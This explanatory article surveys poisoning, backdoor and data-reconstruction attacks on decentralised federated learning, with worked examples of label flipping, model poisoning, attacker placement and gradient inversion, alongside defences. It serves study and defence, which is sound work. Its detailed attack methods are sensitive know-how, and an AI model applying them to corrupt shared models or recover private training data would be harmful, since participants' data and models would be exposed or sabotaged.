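# Poisoning and inference attacks on decentralised federated learning, and layered defences against them

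## How decentralised federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Decentralised federated learning (DFL) lets several devices or organisations train a machine learning model together without pooling their data or using a central server. Each participant, or node, trains its own copy of the model on its own data. It sends the copy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to certain other nodes, its neighbours, and averages the parameters it receives into its own copy. The raw data never leave the node. A dishonest node can send its neighbours harmful parameters (a poisoning attack) or study the parameters they send for traces of their data (an inference attack).

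### Federated learning with a server

The first version of federated learning used a server. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private to collect. In Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own examples and returns the new parameters. The server averages them, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and uses the result to start the next round. To test whether averaging neural networks produces a useful model, the team averaged a pair of digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average made smaller errors on the full training set than either original model when both had started from the same values,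 but it was a bad model when they had started from different random values. FedAvg meets this condition by starting every phone from a common model in each round.

### One round without the server

DFL nodes normally start from the same parameter values too, but no server sends them a common model after that, so their models become more and less alike as training goes on. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, describe a round of D-PSGD, which most other protocols resemble. Each node trains its model on a batch of its own examples, then sends the result to every neighbour and receives theirs. It merges the received models with its own and starts the next round from the merged model. The nodes repeat this until the models stop improving or a fixed number of rounds is over.

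The merging step is a weighted average:

$$\theta_i^{+} = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the list of parameters that node $j$ holds after its local training, and $\theta_i^{+}$ is node $i$'s new model. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model. The sum runs over node $i$ and its neighbours; every other node has weight zero. Any formula for this step is called an aggregation rule, and many defences replace the plain average with a rule that is harder to manipulate. Suppose a node and one honest neighbour have the values 0.2 and 0.4 for some parameter, and a malicious neighbour sends 30. With equal weights, the new value is 10.2, far from both honest values.

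Pasquini and colleagues use equal weights. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) sets $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(d_i, d_j))$ for neighbours, where $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, and each node keeps the remaining weight for its own model. The weights each node assigns then sum to 1, and so do the weights assigned to each node, including its own. As a result, no node counts for more than another in the long run. If the nodes stopped training and only kept averaging, they would all converge to the plain average of the models they had at that point, provided that every node can reach every other through a chain of neighbours.

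*Decentralized Federated Learning* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2024) describes other designs, some in which a different participant does the averaging for everyone in each round and some that record the models on a blockchain. The attacks and defences below concern the simpler design in which each node averages for itself.

### Topologies

The pattern of connections, or topology, determines whose models a node receives and how long a change at one node takes to reach another. In a ring, each node has two neighbours. In a star, one hub exchanges models with all the other nodes, which connect only to the hub. In a fully connected network, every node exchanges models with every other node. The figures below are calculated from the two weighting formulas for a network of ten nodes.

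| Topology | Links | Neighbours per node | Longest path | Weight of one neighbour (Gabrielli and Tolomei's formula) | Weight of one neighbour (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 5 steps | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Star | 9 | 9 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 2 steps | 1/10 | 1/10 at the hub, 1/2 elsewhere |
| Fully connected | 45 | 9 | 1 step | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The choice of weights matters a great deal in a star network. With equal weights, an outer node takes half of its new model from the hub. Under repeated averaging, the hub's starting model would make up about 36 per cent of the final model, which makes the hub an attractive position for an attacker.

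Influence also fades with distance. Pasquini and colleagues calculate that in a row of five nodes, the last node's model reaches the first after four rounds of blending with a weight of 1/54, compared with 1/2 for the direct neighbour's model. In a sparse network, a node's model therefore mostly reflects its own data and that of nearby nodes, at least until the models converge.

Experiments tend to use small networks. In their work on *DART*, a tool for testing DFL models under attack, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2024) used ten nodes in ring, star, fully connected and random networks. Researchers have no agreed practice for placing attackers. Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed seven earlier studies and found attackers placed at random, by hand, on the best-connected nodes, or last in the list. A defence can therefore look good because the attackers were placed where they could do little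 harm.

### Data that differ between nodes

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every node's examples are independent random draws from the same distribution. Real nodes rarely have such data, since one person might photograph dogs and another food. When the distributions differ, the data are non-IID, and honest nodes train different models. A detector that looks for unusual models can mistake an honest node with unusual data for an attacker.

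To study this, researchers take an ordinary dataset and deal it out unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, introduced a way to do so over a continuous range. For each client they drew a random mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions that sum to 1. A single number, alpha, controls the spread. At very large alpha every client has the same mix; as alpha approaches zero each client has one class only. With ten equally common classes, the share of a given class on one client typically strays from 10 per cent by about 3 percentage points at an alpha of 100, and by about 21 points at an alpha of 1. (Other authors often apply alpha to each class separately instead of dividing it among the classes, so equal alphas in two papers need not mean equal skew.)

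Unevenly split data can greatly reduce accuracy even with no attacker present. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, FedAvg reached 30.1 per cent accuracy, against 86.0 per cent for a model trained on all the data in one place. Adding momentum to the server's update, which carries part of each change over into the next round, raised accuracy to 76.9 per cent. A DFL network has no server that could apply momentum this way. Results on defences may also not be comparable if their data splits differ. Feng and colleagues, for instance, split their data evenly, which makes it easier to tell honest models from poisoned ones.

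### What removing the server changes

Most work on DFL, including *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), presents it as a way to avoid relying on a single server. Training stops if that server fails, but a DFL network can continue after losing a node. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* that an attacker who takes over the server can corrupt the model for everyone or leak what the clients sent.

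But without a server, the participants must do its jobs themselves. Hallaji and colleagues list these as verifying the participants, aggregating their models and sending out the result. No participant sees every model, so none can compare them all to find an outlier. In a ring of ten nodes with one attacker, only a tenth of the network is malicious, but half of the models that each of the attacker's two neighbours receives are malicious, so neither neighbour can rely on a majority to identify the bad model.

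Each DFL node also sees more than a client in server-based learning, because it receives each neighbour's model separately, whereas the client receives only the average of everyone's models. This helps both defenders and attackers inspect the models. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that it makes DFL worse for privacy than server-based learning. In their survey, Li and colleagues report other work that reaches the opposite conclusion for some protocols, and the dispute is still unresolved.

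Defenders do have one advantage in DFL, because each node can test the models it receives on its own data. Some defences for server-based learning discard the models that do worst on a set of test examples, but Feng and colleagues object that the server would first have to collect those examples, which federated learning tries to avoid. How much a DFL node's tests reveal depends on its data. For example, a node with only pictures of cats and dogs cannot tell whether a neighbour's model misclassifies trucks.

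### Who attacks, and what each attacker can see and alter

The curious node (also called "honest-but-curious", "semi-honest" or "passive") follows the protocol, training correctly and sending the resulting models, but it also stores and analyses everything its neighbours send. Because it alters nothing, inspecting its models will never expose it.

A malicious, or Byzantine, node sees the same things and can also depart from the protocol arbitrarily. It may train on tampered data or alter its parameters before sending them. Pasquini and colleagues note that it can send a different model to each neighbour, whereas a malicious client in server-based learning can submit only one model per round, to the server. If it waits to send last, it can also fit its model to the ones it has just received. It has no direct access to an honest node's data or to that node's choice of weights. Studies differ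 in how much they assume an attacker knows about the rest of the network. Gabrielli and Tolomei assume it knows the entire topology, so that no defence appears effective merely because the attacker lacks this information, while Pasquini and colleagues' passive attacker starts out knowing only its own neighbours.

Colluding nodes pool what they receive and coordinate what they send. The danger grows faster than the number of colluders, because nodes in different places receive different information about the same victim. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies colluders who all follow the protocol and attack secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows a node only the weighted sum of its neighbours' models. By combining several of these sums, the colluders can recover individual models. The colluders may also all belong to one adversary. *Threats to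 Federated Learning* (2020) uses the term *Sybil attack* for a single attacker who runs many fake participants or reuses ones it has already compromised. A DFL network has no server to check who joins, so it needs some other way to keep such participants out.

An outsider controls no node and works on the network between nodes. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), an eavesdropper on an unencrypted link needs little more than a packet-capture tool to read models in transit. Standard transport encryption (TLS, also used for web pages) prevents this, but the eavesdropper can still see which machines communicate and when. An active outsider, called a man in the middle, relays the traffic and can change a model in transit, which makes the honest sender look like a poisoner. *RESIST* (2025) treats such attacks as compromised links, which may change from moment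 to moment, and treats a malicious node as the special case in which the compromised links stay fixed. Anyone who can query the finished model is also an outsider and may try to infer private facts from its answers.

### Four layers of defence

Defences against these attackers act in four places, or layers (the word has nothing to do with the layers of a neural network).

- **The device.** The node protects itself, for example by watching its own software for signs of compromise or by changing its training data so that the model gives less away.
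- **The link.** Encryption and authentication belong here. So does the work of Martínez Beltrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating communications threats in decentralized federated learning through moving target defense*, since moving target defence means changing a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.
- **The received model.** The node examines each model that arrives, and may reject it, shrink its influence, or use an aggregation rule such as the median that extreme values cannot drag far.
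- **The topology.** The node chooses its neighbours, or changes them after an alarm.

The basic case for combining layers is that no single layer covers every attacker. Encryption does not stop a malicious neighbour, because the neighbour is the intended recipient and holds the key. Filters on received models do not stop a curious node, because it sends unpoisoned models. Several of the combinations come from overlapping groups at the universities of Zurich and Murcia and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus, and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, funded the University of Zurich's *CyberDFL* project. Their results are therefore less independent than the number of papers suggests.

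### How experiments measure damage

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly. The F1 score combines precision and recall. For a given class, precision (P) is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the class's examples that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low. Averaging F1 over the classes gives one score for the model, and a broken model usually scores lower on this average than on accuracy. For example, if a model puts every image into the same one of ten equally common classes, its accuracy is 10 per cent and its average F1 is 1.8 per cent. Feng and colleagues' results contain long runs of F1 scores close to 1.8 per cent, which suggests that those models were putting every example into a single class.

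They average F1 over the honest nodes only, because the performance of the attacker's own model doesn't matter. They vary the poisoned node ratio, the share of nodes the attacker controls, from 0 to 90 per cent. With ten nodes, the F1 score at 90 per cent comes from a single honest model.

Overall scores miss attacks with a narrow aim. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests the malicious nodes relabelled every handwritten 7 as a 4. In another they planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that a chosen trigger sets off: they stamped an X on the training images of class 4, so that the model would read any image with an X as class 4. Average F1 barely moved under either attack, even with 90 per cent of the nodes poisoned. The attack success rate does register them. For the relabelling attack it is the share of true 7s that honest nodes' models classify as 4. For the backdoor it is, roughly, the share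 of stamped images from other classes that they classify as 4. (The published formula leaves in the denominator any class 4 images that the model gets wrong, which lowers the rate slightly.)

Papers on detectors also use accuracy and F1, but to measure how well a detector sorts nodes or models into honest and malicious. Recall is then the share of attackers that the detector catches. Accuracy can mislead, because with one attacker among ten nodes, a detector that never raises an alarm is 90 per cent accurate.

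## Poisoning attacks and how they spread from node to node

When a malicious node sends out a harmful model, its neighbours average it into their own models and, in the next round, pass some of the harm on to nodes that have no direct link to the attacker. The attacker can produce the harmful model by tampering with its training data (data poisoning) or with the parameters after training (model poisoning).

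### Tampering with the training data

The simplest form of data poisoning is label flipping, in which the attacker keeps the training examples but changes their labels. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a simulated road network where vehicles broadcast their position, speed and acceleration. In the simulation, 94 of the vehicles trained a detector to recognise malicious messages that flood the network. The attacker relabelled malicious messages as benign in the training data of the vehicles it had compromised. It needed access to those vehicles' labels, but no knowledge of any vehicle's model.

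A vehicle that trained alone on correct labels mistook 23 per cent of malicious messages for benign ones. When the attacker relabelled all its malicious training messages as benign, this error rate rose to 100 per cent. Sharing models weakened the attack. The error rate was 55 per cent when the attacker relabelled all the malicious messages on the 25 best-connected vehicles, and 85 per cent when the attacker did so on the 70 best-connected.

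An attacker can also alter the examples themselves. Demir and colleagues planted a backdoor by overwriting the position in some messages with the coordinates (0, 0) and labelling those messages benign. A malicious message that gives this position should then get past the detector. The point lies inside the simulated area, so it does not look suspicious by itself. When a vehicle trained alone, the backdoor worked 94 per cent of the time after the attacker had altered a tenth of the training data. In the shared network of 94 vehicles, poisoning ten gave an average success rate of just over 20 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent required poisoning 70.

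A node that trains on poisoned data still follows the normal training procedure, which limits how far its model can differ from those of honest nodes. An attacker who edits the model's parameters directly does not face this limit.

### Tampering with the model

The crudest poisoning attack is to send other nodes random noise instead of a trained model. Jia, Fang and Gong tested this in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (NeurIPS 2025), using a fully connected network of 20 nodes, six of them malicious. The malicious nodes sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200, which requires no knowledge of the other nodes. When the honest nodes used plain averaging, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.7 to 8.9 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. When they took the median of each parameter instead, it fell only from 64.4 to 61.7 per cent, because extreme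 values have little effect on the median.

Reversing the model does more harm for its size. Suppose six honest nodes in a fully connected network of ten all hold the value $w$ for a parameter, and four attackers send $-w$. The average is $(6w - 4w)/10 = 0.2w$, so the attackers have cut the parameter to a fifth of its honest value by sending numbers no larger than those of the honest nodes. An attacker can also boost its update by multiplying the change that training made to its model by, say, ten. The update then counts as much as ten honest ones in a plain average.

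Large or reversed values stand out, so optimised attacks search for a harmful model that still resembles an honest one. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DMPA*, adapt three from server-based learning. The first, LIE (short for "a little is enough"), sends

$$\mu - z\sigma$$

for each parameter, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the parameter's mean and standard deviation across the attackers' own, honestly trained models, and $z$ is a small number. If the mean is 0.30, the standard deviation 0.05 and $z$ is 1.5, the attackers send 0.225, a value that an honest node might well hold. One such shift is harmless, but the attackers apply it to every parameter at once. Min-Max moves its model in a harmful direction for as long as its distance from every other model stays within the largest distance between two honest ones. Min-Sum sets a similar limit on the sum of the squared distances. Other attacks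 exploit the workings of one particular defence, such as a rule that clips oversized updates.

### General damage, chosen errors and backdoors

Attackers can use these methods for three aims. The first is to make the honest nodes' models worse on every kind of input, as the noise attack does, or as happens when every training example gets a random label. The second is to cause chosen errors while leaving most predictions unchanged, as when the vehicles' detector lets malicious messages through. The third is to plant a backdoor, which causes errors only when the attacker adds the trigger.

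General damage is the easiest to notice because any node can see its accuracy fall on its own test data, so Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) chose to study backdoors in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*. They point out that poisoning more data or boosting the update more makes the trigger work more often, but also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which may alert the victims.

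### How a poisoned value moves around a ring

A ring of five nodes, one of them an attacker, shows how far the harm travels. The example tracks a single parameter. The four honest nodes start at 0 and do no further training. In each round, every honest node replaces its value with the mean of its own value and those of its two neighbours. The attacker sends 1 in every round, whatever it receives.

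In the first round, each of the attacker's two neighbours averages 1, 0 and 0, and moves to 1/3. The two far nodes average only zeros and stay at 0. In the second round, each neighbour averages 1, 1/3 and 0, and moves to 4/9. Each far node averages 1/3, 0 and 0, and moves to 1/9.

| Round | Attacker | Each neighbour | Each far node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
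| 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

All the honest nodes drift towards 1, and after the first few rounds the remaining distance shrinks by about 13 per cent per round. The attacker is only one node in five, but it determines the value they all approach because it is the only node that never changes its own. If an honest node had started at 1 and averaged like the rest, the network would have settled at 1/5.

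Real nodes keep training, which pulls each honest model back towards the values that suit its own data. Suppose 0 is the best value for the honest nodes' data and local training halves each node's distance from 0 after every averaging step. The values of the attacker's neighbours then settle at 4/19 (about 0.21) and those of the far nodes at 1/19 (about 0.05), so the harm falls to a quarter with the second step away from the attacker. If training removes only a tenth of the distance, the values settle at 0.63 and 0.47. The harm therefore depends on how strongly training on honest data counteracts the attacker's influence.

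Training on honest data counteracts errors on ordinary images, since every node has such images with correct labels. Honest nodes have no examples that contain a backdoor's trigger, so their data do little to correct the backdoor directly, but training can still weaken it by changing the parameters it relies on. When Gabrielli and Tolomei planted a backdoor at one node of a ring, it spread only a limited number of steps from the source before disappearing.

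### Attacks designed for networks without a server

In server-based learning, a poisoned model that gets past the server reaches every participant in the same round. A DFL attacker has to work through its neighbours. Feng and colleagues designed the Decentralized Model Poisoning Attack (DMPA) for colluding nodes that know one another's models and none of the honest ones. The attackers first train honestly. They then compute a correlation matrix from the differences between their models, and find its leading eigenvector, which marks the main pattern in which the models vary. If $U$ stands for their models and $P$ for the part of the models that lies along this pattern, they compute

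$$-U + P$$

This cancels the part along the pattern and reverses the rest. The attackers average the results, then restore the unaveraged values at the positions of each model's largest parameters so that averaging does not weaken the attack.

Feng and colleagues tested DMPA with four attackers among ten nodes, IID data and ten rounds of training. In a fully connected network with plain averaging, the honest nodes' average F1 on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 per cent, about the same as for a model that assigns every image to one class. Under the three older attacks it was between 67 and 74 per cent. The difference was small on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, where F1 was 86 per cent under DMPA and 88 to 90 per cent under the others.

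DMPA gives the lowest F1 in 26 of the paper's 36 combinations of dataset, topology and aggregation rule, although the paper describes it as the most damaging attack in every setting. The largest exceptions involve Krum, a rule by which a node adopts the single model closest to the others. With Krum in a fully connected network, LIE reduced F1 on CIFAR-10 to 23 per cent, while DMPA reduced it only to 57 per cent. A defender who prepares only for DMPA would therefore miss worse attacks in some networks.

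#### Sending each neighbour a different model

DMPA's attackers could also work in a system with a server, but some other attacks could not, because they rely on sending different models to different neighbours. For example, in a network of three nodes that all exchange models and take plain averages, one attacker can stop the two honest nodes from learning from each other. If honest node X holds 0.2 for some parameter and honest node Y holds 0.6, the attacker can send −0.2 to X and 1.0 to Y. X's new value is then (0.2 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2 and Y's is (0.6 + 0.2 + 1.0)/3 = 0.6, so neither changes. The attacker could not do this by sending both nodes the same value. The dissensus attack also sends neighbours different models, but does so to push their models apart.

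Jia and colleagues build on this idea to give the attackers better models than everyone else. Their example is a group of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where a few of them secretly want the most accurate model for themselves. These attackers exchange honest models with one another. To every other node they send a model designed to leave that node behind, but not so far behind that its own models become useless to them. For each victim $i$ they minimise

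$$\lVert \theta_i^{+} - \theta_i \rVert^2 - \lambda \lVert \theta_i^{+} - \bar\theta_i \rVert^2$$

$\theta_i$ is the victim's model before averaging, $\theta_i^{+}$ is its model afterwards, and $\bar\theta_i$ is the model it would have got from the honest nodes alone. The first term keeps the victim close to what it learned from its own data, which the attackers want to collect in the next round. The second term drives it away from what it would have learned from others, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The attackers work out the best values for $\theta_i^{+}$, then the models they must send to produce them. They start attacking only once their own training has slowed down, because victims that never become accurate would have learned nothing worth collecting.

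The attackers can make this calculation because they know the aggregation rule and the network is fully connected, so they receive every honest model. In a ring, an attacker would not see the model that its victim receives from the victim's other neighbour, so it could not calculate these values exactly.

The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on non-IID CIFAR-10 data when six of the 20 nodes were attackers. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging.

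| Rule | Attackers | Honest nodes | Attackers if they train only with one another | All nodes without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 47.5 | 32.6 | 50.5 | 62.7 |
| Median | 54.3 | 42.5 | 50.5 | 64.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.7 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 64.4 |

The attackers beat the honest nodes by at least 11 percentage points under each rule. But under plain averaging they would have done better to leave and train among themselves, and the same was true on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They did gain from staying under the median and the trimmed mean. On CIFAR-10, though, their models were still worse than honest cooperation would have given them, so the attack makes sense there only for someone who cares more about beating rivals than about accuracy.

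In Jia, Fang and Gong's 2023 preprint of the same work, $\lambda$ is 0 for plain averaging, so the attack does to each victim what the three-node example does to X and Y. This fits the honest nodes' result of 32.6 per cent, which is hardly better than the 30.7 per cent they reach when each trains alone. The preprint also reports leads of 6.9 to 18.9 points under four other defensive rules. It proposes using cryptography to force each node to send everyone the same model. This would weaken the attack but not end it, because the attackers could still choose one harmful model for all their victims.

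#### Weakening the honest nodes' influence

*User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different attack, which aims to reduce the influence of honest models on what the network learns. The attack leaves every connection in place, unlike an eclipse attack, which cuts a node off by surrounding it with malicious peers. The malicious node needs only the models its neighbours send it and the similarity limits that honest nodes use to screen models, which it knows because it is a legitimate participant.

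The attacker builds a graph from the models it receives, in which each model is a point and the links record how the models relate. It then trains a graph neural network, which updates each point from its neighbours, to reproduce these relations as inaccurately as possible. It combines the distorted relations with the features of the honest models to produce the model it sends out. The attacker tries to raise the honest nodes' training error while keeping its own model within the similarity limits.

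The tests ran for 50 rounds on ring and grid networks, with 40 honest nodes and five or ten attackers. The models were support vector machines, which are much simpler than the neural networks in the other studies. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that the attack reduced accuracy by 49.5 per cent, but their results give this figure as the difference from an earlier poisoning attack on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, not from training without an attack. Compared with training without an attack, five attackers raised training error from about 3 to 5 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.2 to 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Ten attackers raised it to 13 on CIFAR-10.

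The attack did more harm in the ring than in the grid. With ten attackers, accuracy on MNIST was 21.3 per cent lower in the ring, where an honest node has only two neighbours and so fewer honest models to dilute a bad one. The evidence that the attack escapes detection is weaker. Li and colleagues found that its malicious models were closer to the honest ones than those produced by two rival attacks, but they did not report how many of them a working filter would have rejected.

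### Backdoors in peer-to-peer networks

In the vehicle experiments, a backdoor succeeded only when most of the nodes were malicious. Syros and colleagues had far more success with three malicious nodes out of 60, by combining data poisoning with model poisoning. Each attacker put the trigger on half of its training images, relabelled them as the target class, trained for five passes over the data and multiplied its update by ten. The other nodes used plain averaging. In the standard setting, every node had 5,200 images from EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits, and the nodes were connected in a small-world network, in which most nodes are only a few steps apart.

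By the time the honest nodes reached 97 per cent accuracy on clean images, the backdoor worked about 99 per cent of the time. The strongest attacker knew about the whole network and could choose which nodes to compromise. When an attacker knew about only a fifth of the nodes and had to choose among those, the backdoor still worked 98 per cent of the time. Both attackers saw only the models that their own neighbours sent.

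On the MNIST-like datasets, the attack's success rate peaked in the first rounds, when accuracy was still low, then fell as the honest nodes' updates offset the attackers', and rose again as training continued. A smaller boost or fewer attackers lowered the early peak. Honest training also counteracted the attack in the ring example, but here the attack eventually succeeded. On CIFAR-10, with three attackers among 30 nodes, the success rate did not dip, and the backdoor worked almost every time after about 100 rounds.

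Non-IID data helped the attackers because their boosted updates overpower honest ones more easily when few honest nodes hold enough correct examples of the target class. Lost messages also helped while the models were still fairly inaccurate, since each missing honest update gave the malicious ones more weight.

Syros and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the three nodes. One picked them at random, and the others used measures of a node's importance, such as its number of neighbours or its PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with well-connected neighbours. When the models had reached 90 to 93 per cent accuracy, backdoors from the most important nodes were generally about twice as successful as those from random ones. By 97 per cent accuracy, the choice hardly mattered. In this setting, backdoors from important nodes succeeded sooner, which matters if the nodes stop training early.

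They also found that scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have very many connections, were the most vulnerable, and they attributed this to the hubs. But their scale-free network had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world network and 166 in the random one, so some of its vulnerability may come from having more connections.

### Why the attacker's position matters

Placing attackers at the nodes that rank as most important individually can leave them with fewer honest neighbours than another placement would. In a ring of ten nodes, two adjacent attackers have only two honest neighbours between them, while two on opposite sides have four. Every node in the ring is equally well connected, so both placements look the same when nodes are scored individually.

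Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore score the whole set of attackers together. They assume that each attacker adds a disturbance of the same size to its model in every round, and calculate how much of it reaches the honest nodes through averaging alone. Their measure, Byzantine Placement Influence, is

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}$$

$H$ is the set of honest nodes, $B$ the set of attackers and $T$ the number of rounds. $W$ is the matrix of averaging weights $w_{ij}$, and the entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the share of node $k$'s model that reaches node $i$ after $t$ rounds of averaging. Over two rounds in the five-node ring, the attacker's shares add up to 5/9 at each of its neighbours and 1/9 at each far node. $\Phi_2$ is the average of these sums over the four honest nodes, which is 1/3.

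An attacker needs a full map of the network to calculate the score, but doesn't need data or training runs. Trying every possible set of attackers takes too long in a large network, so Greedy-BPI adds attackers one at a time, always choosing the node that raises the score most. Swap-BPI then exchanges single nodes until no exchange improves the score.

Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the placements with five attackers among 50 nodes, using MNIST with IID data, plain averaging and 30 rounds. They built six kinds of network with similar numbers of links, averaging between four and five per node, so that extra connections could not explain the differences. To cause general damage, each attacker added a vector 64 times as long as its own first model, and all the attackers' vectors pointed in the same direction. For the backdoor, each attacker put a small white square on a fifth of its training images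 and relabelled those images as 0, but did not use boosting. The table compares attackers placed at random, on the nodes with the most neighbours, and by Swap-BPI.

| Network | Loss of accuracy, in points: random / most neighbours / Swap-BPI | Backdoor success, in per cent: random / most neighbours / Swap-BPI |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of small, fully connected groups | 18.2 / 18.4 / 21.2 | 38.6 / 37.0 / 44.0 |
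| Dragonfly (similar groups with more links between them) | 19.8 / 19.9 / 20.8 | 41.4 / 39.1 / 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 / 19.6 / 20.5 | 19.7 / 49.6 / 59.5 |
| Loosely linked communities | 16.1 / 20.6 / 21.3 | 27.2 / 56.0 / 64.7 |
| Dense core with a sparse periphery | 13.1 / 19.3 / 20.8 | 17.0 / 50.4 / 60.6 |
| Random points linked to nearby points | 15.2 / 15.3 / 20.6 | 32.3 / 29.3 / 48.9 |

The attackers' position mattered most for the backdoor attack. In the core-periphery network, moving the same five attackers from random positions to well-chosen ones raised the backdoor's success rate from 17 to 61 per cent. Choosing attackers by their number of neighbours worked well in networks with hubs or a core, but no better than chance in the network of randomly scattered points. A rival method that places attackers far apart did well in the networks where counting neighbours did badly, and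 it narrowly beat Swap-BPI on backdoors in the dragonfly network. The results come from five runs per setting, and several of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

These backdoors were much less successful than those of Syros and colleagues, even though a larger share of the nodes was malicious. This may be because Syros and colleagues boosted the updates, trained for up to 200 rounds instead of 30, and gave each node in their standard network an average of 12 neighbours. A poor position in the network hinders an attacker more when the attack has fewer rounds and weaker updates.

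With a server, an attacker's position would make no difference, since the server brings every client within one step of every other. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested how much position matters in DFL when the nodes defend themselves. They repeated tests of BALANCE, a defence in which a node accepts only models close enough to its own, and changed only which four of the 20 nodes in each network were malicious. The backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2 to 99.8 per cent in a random network and from 16.0 to 82.4 per cent in a ring.

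## Inference attacks and what neighbours can learn

A curious node may be able to use the models its neighbours send to rebuild a training image or work out whether a particular patient's record was used in training. It may also be able to map connections between other nodes.

### Why parameters give data away

Nodes train by gradient descent. For each parameter, a node calculates the gradient, the rate at which the model's error on the current examples rises as the parameter increases. It then changes the parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. Anyone who knows the parameters before and after one step can work out the gradients, which depend directly on the examples.

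In the simplest case, they contain the example itself. Suppose a linear layer multiplies each input value $x_k$ by a weight $a_k$, adds up the products and adds a bias $b$:

$$y = \sum_k a_k x_k + b$$

If $L$ is the model's error on a single example, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,x_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

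Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input $x_k$. For example, if two pixels have the values 0.5 and 0.8 and $\partial L/\partial y$ is −0.3, the weight gradients are −0.15 and −0.24 and the bias gradient is −0.3. Dividing gives 0.5 and 0.8. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning rate, because it multiplies both gradients and cancels out. The division fails only if the bias gradient is zero.

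A classifier's gradients usually reveal the label too. The classifier has one output for each class, and only the correct class has a negative bias gradient, because raising its score lowers the error while raising any other score increases it.

Batches make this harder because the node adds up or averages the gradients of all the examples. If $\partial L/\partial y$ is −0.3 for one image and 0.1 for another, the division gives the attacker 1.5 times the first image minus half of the second, and division alone cannot separate the two.

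### Rebuilding images from deeper networks

Image classifiers often begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same weights all over the image, so the division does not work there. Instead, the attacker searches for an image that would have produced the gradient it observed. It starts with a random image $x'$ and a guessed label $\ell'$, and repeatedly adjusts the image to reduce

$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta, x', \ell') - \nabla L(\theta, x, \ell) \rVert^2$$

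Here $\nabla L$ is the list of gradients for all parameters, $\theta$ is the model before the training step, and $x$ and $\ell$ are the real image and label. This method, gradient inversion, is the most common way to reconstruct data in federated learning, according to Li and colleagues. It assumes that similar gradients come from similar images.

Large batches weaken gradient inversion because the attacker has to reconstruct every image at once from a single combined gradient. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images has 49,152 unknown pixel values, yet Pasquini and colleagues still recovered images from batches of that size. In *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) inverted sums of gradients from several nodes, which is much like inverting a larger batch. The recovered images became less accurate as the number of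 nodes rose from two to eight.

Many local training steps cause a different problem. After one step, the change in the model is the gradient times the learning rate. After 100 steps, it is the sum of 100 such changes, and all but the first depend on intermediate models that the attacker never saw. An attacker can treat the total change as an approximate gradient, but the approximation tends to get worse as the model moves further and the node works through different batches. (In a single linear layer trained repeatedly on one example, the division still works, because every gradient is a multiple of the same $x$.)

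The main experiments on DFL avoid most of these difficulties. In Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, nodes take one training step per round, and in Yu and colleagues' experiments, nodes usually have two examples each. These results provide little evidence about nodes that make several passes over thousands of images between exchanges.

### How a neighbour obtains the gradient

A server has each client's starting model because it sent that model out. A DFL node receives only its neighbour's trained model. To find the gradient, it also needs the neighbour's model from before training, which is the average from the end of the previous round.

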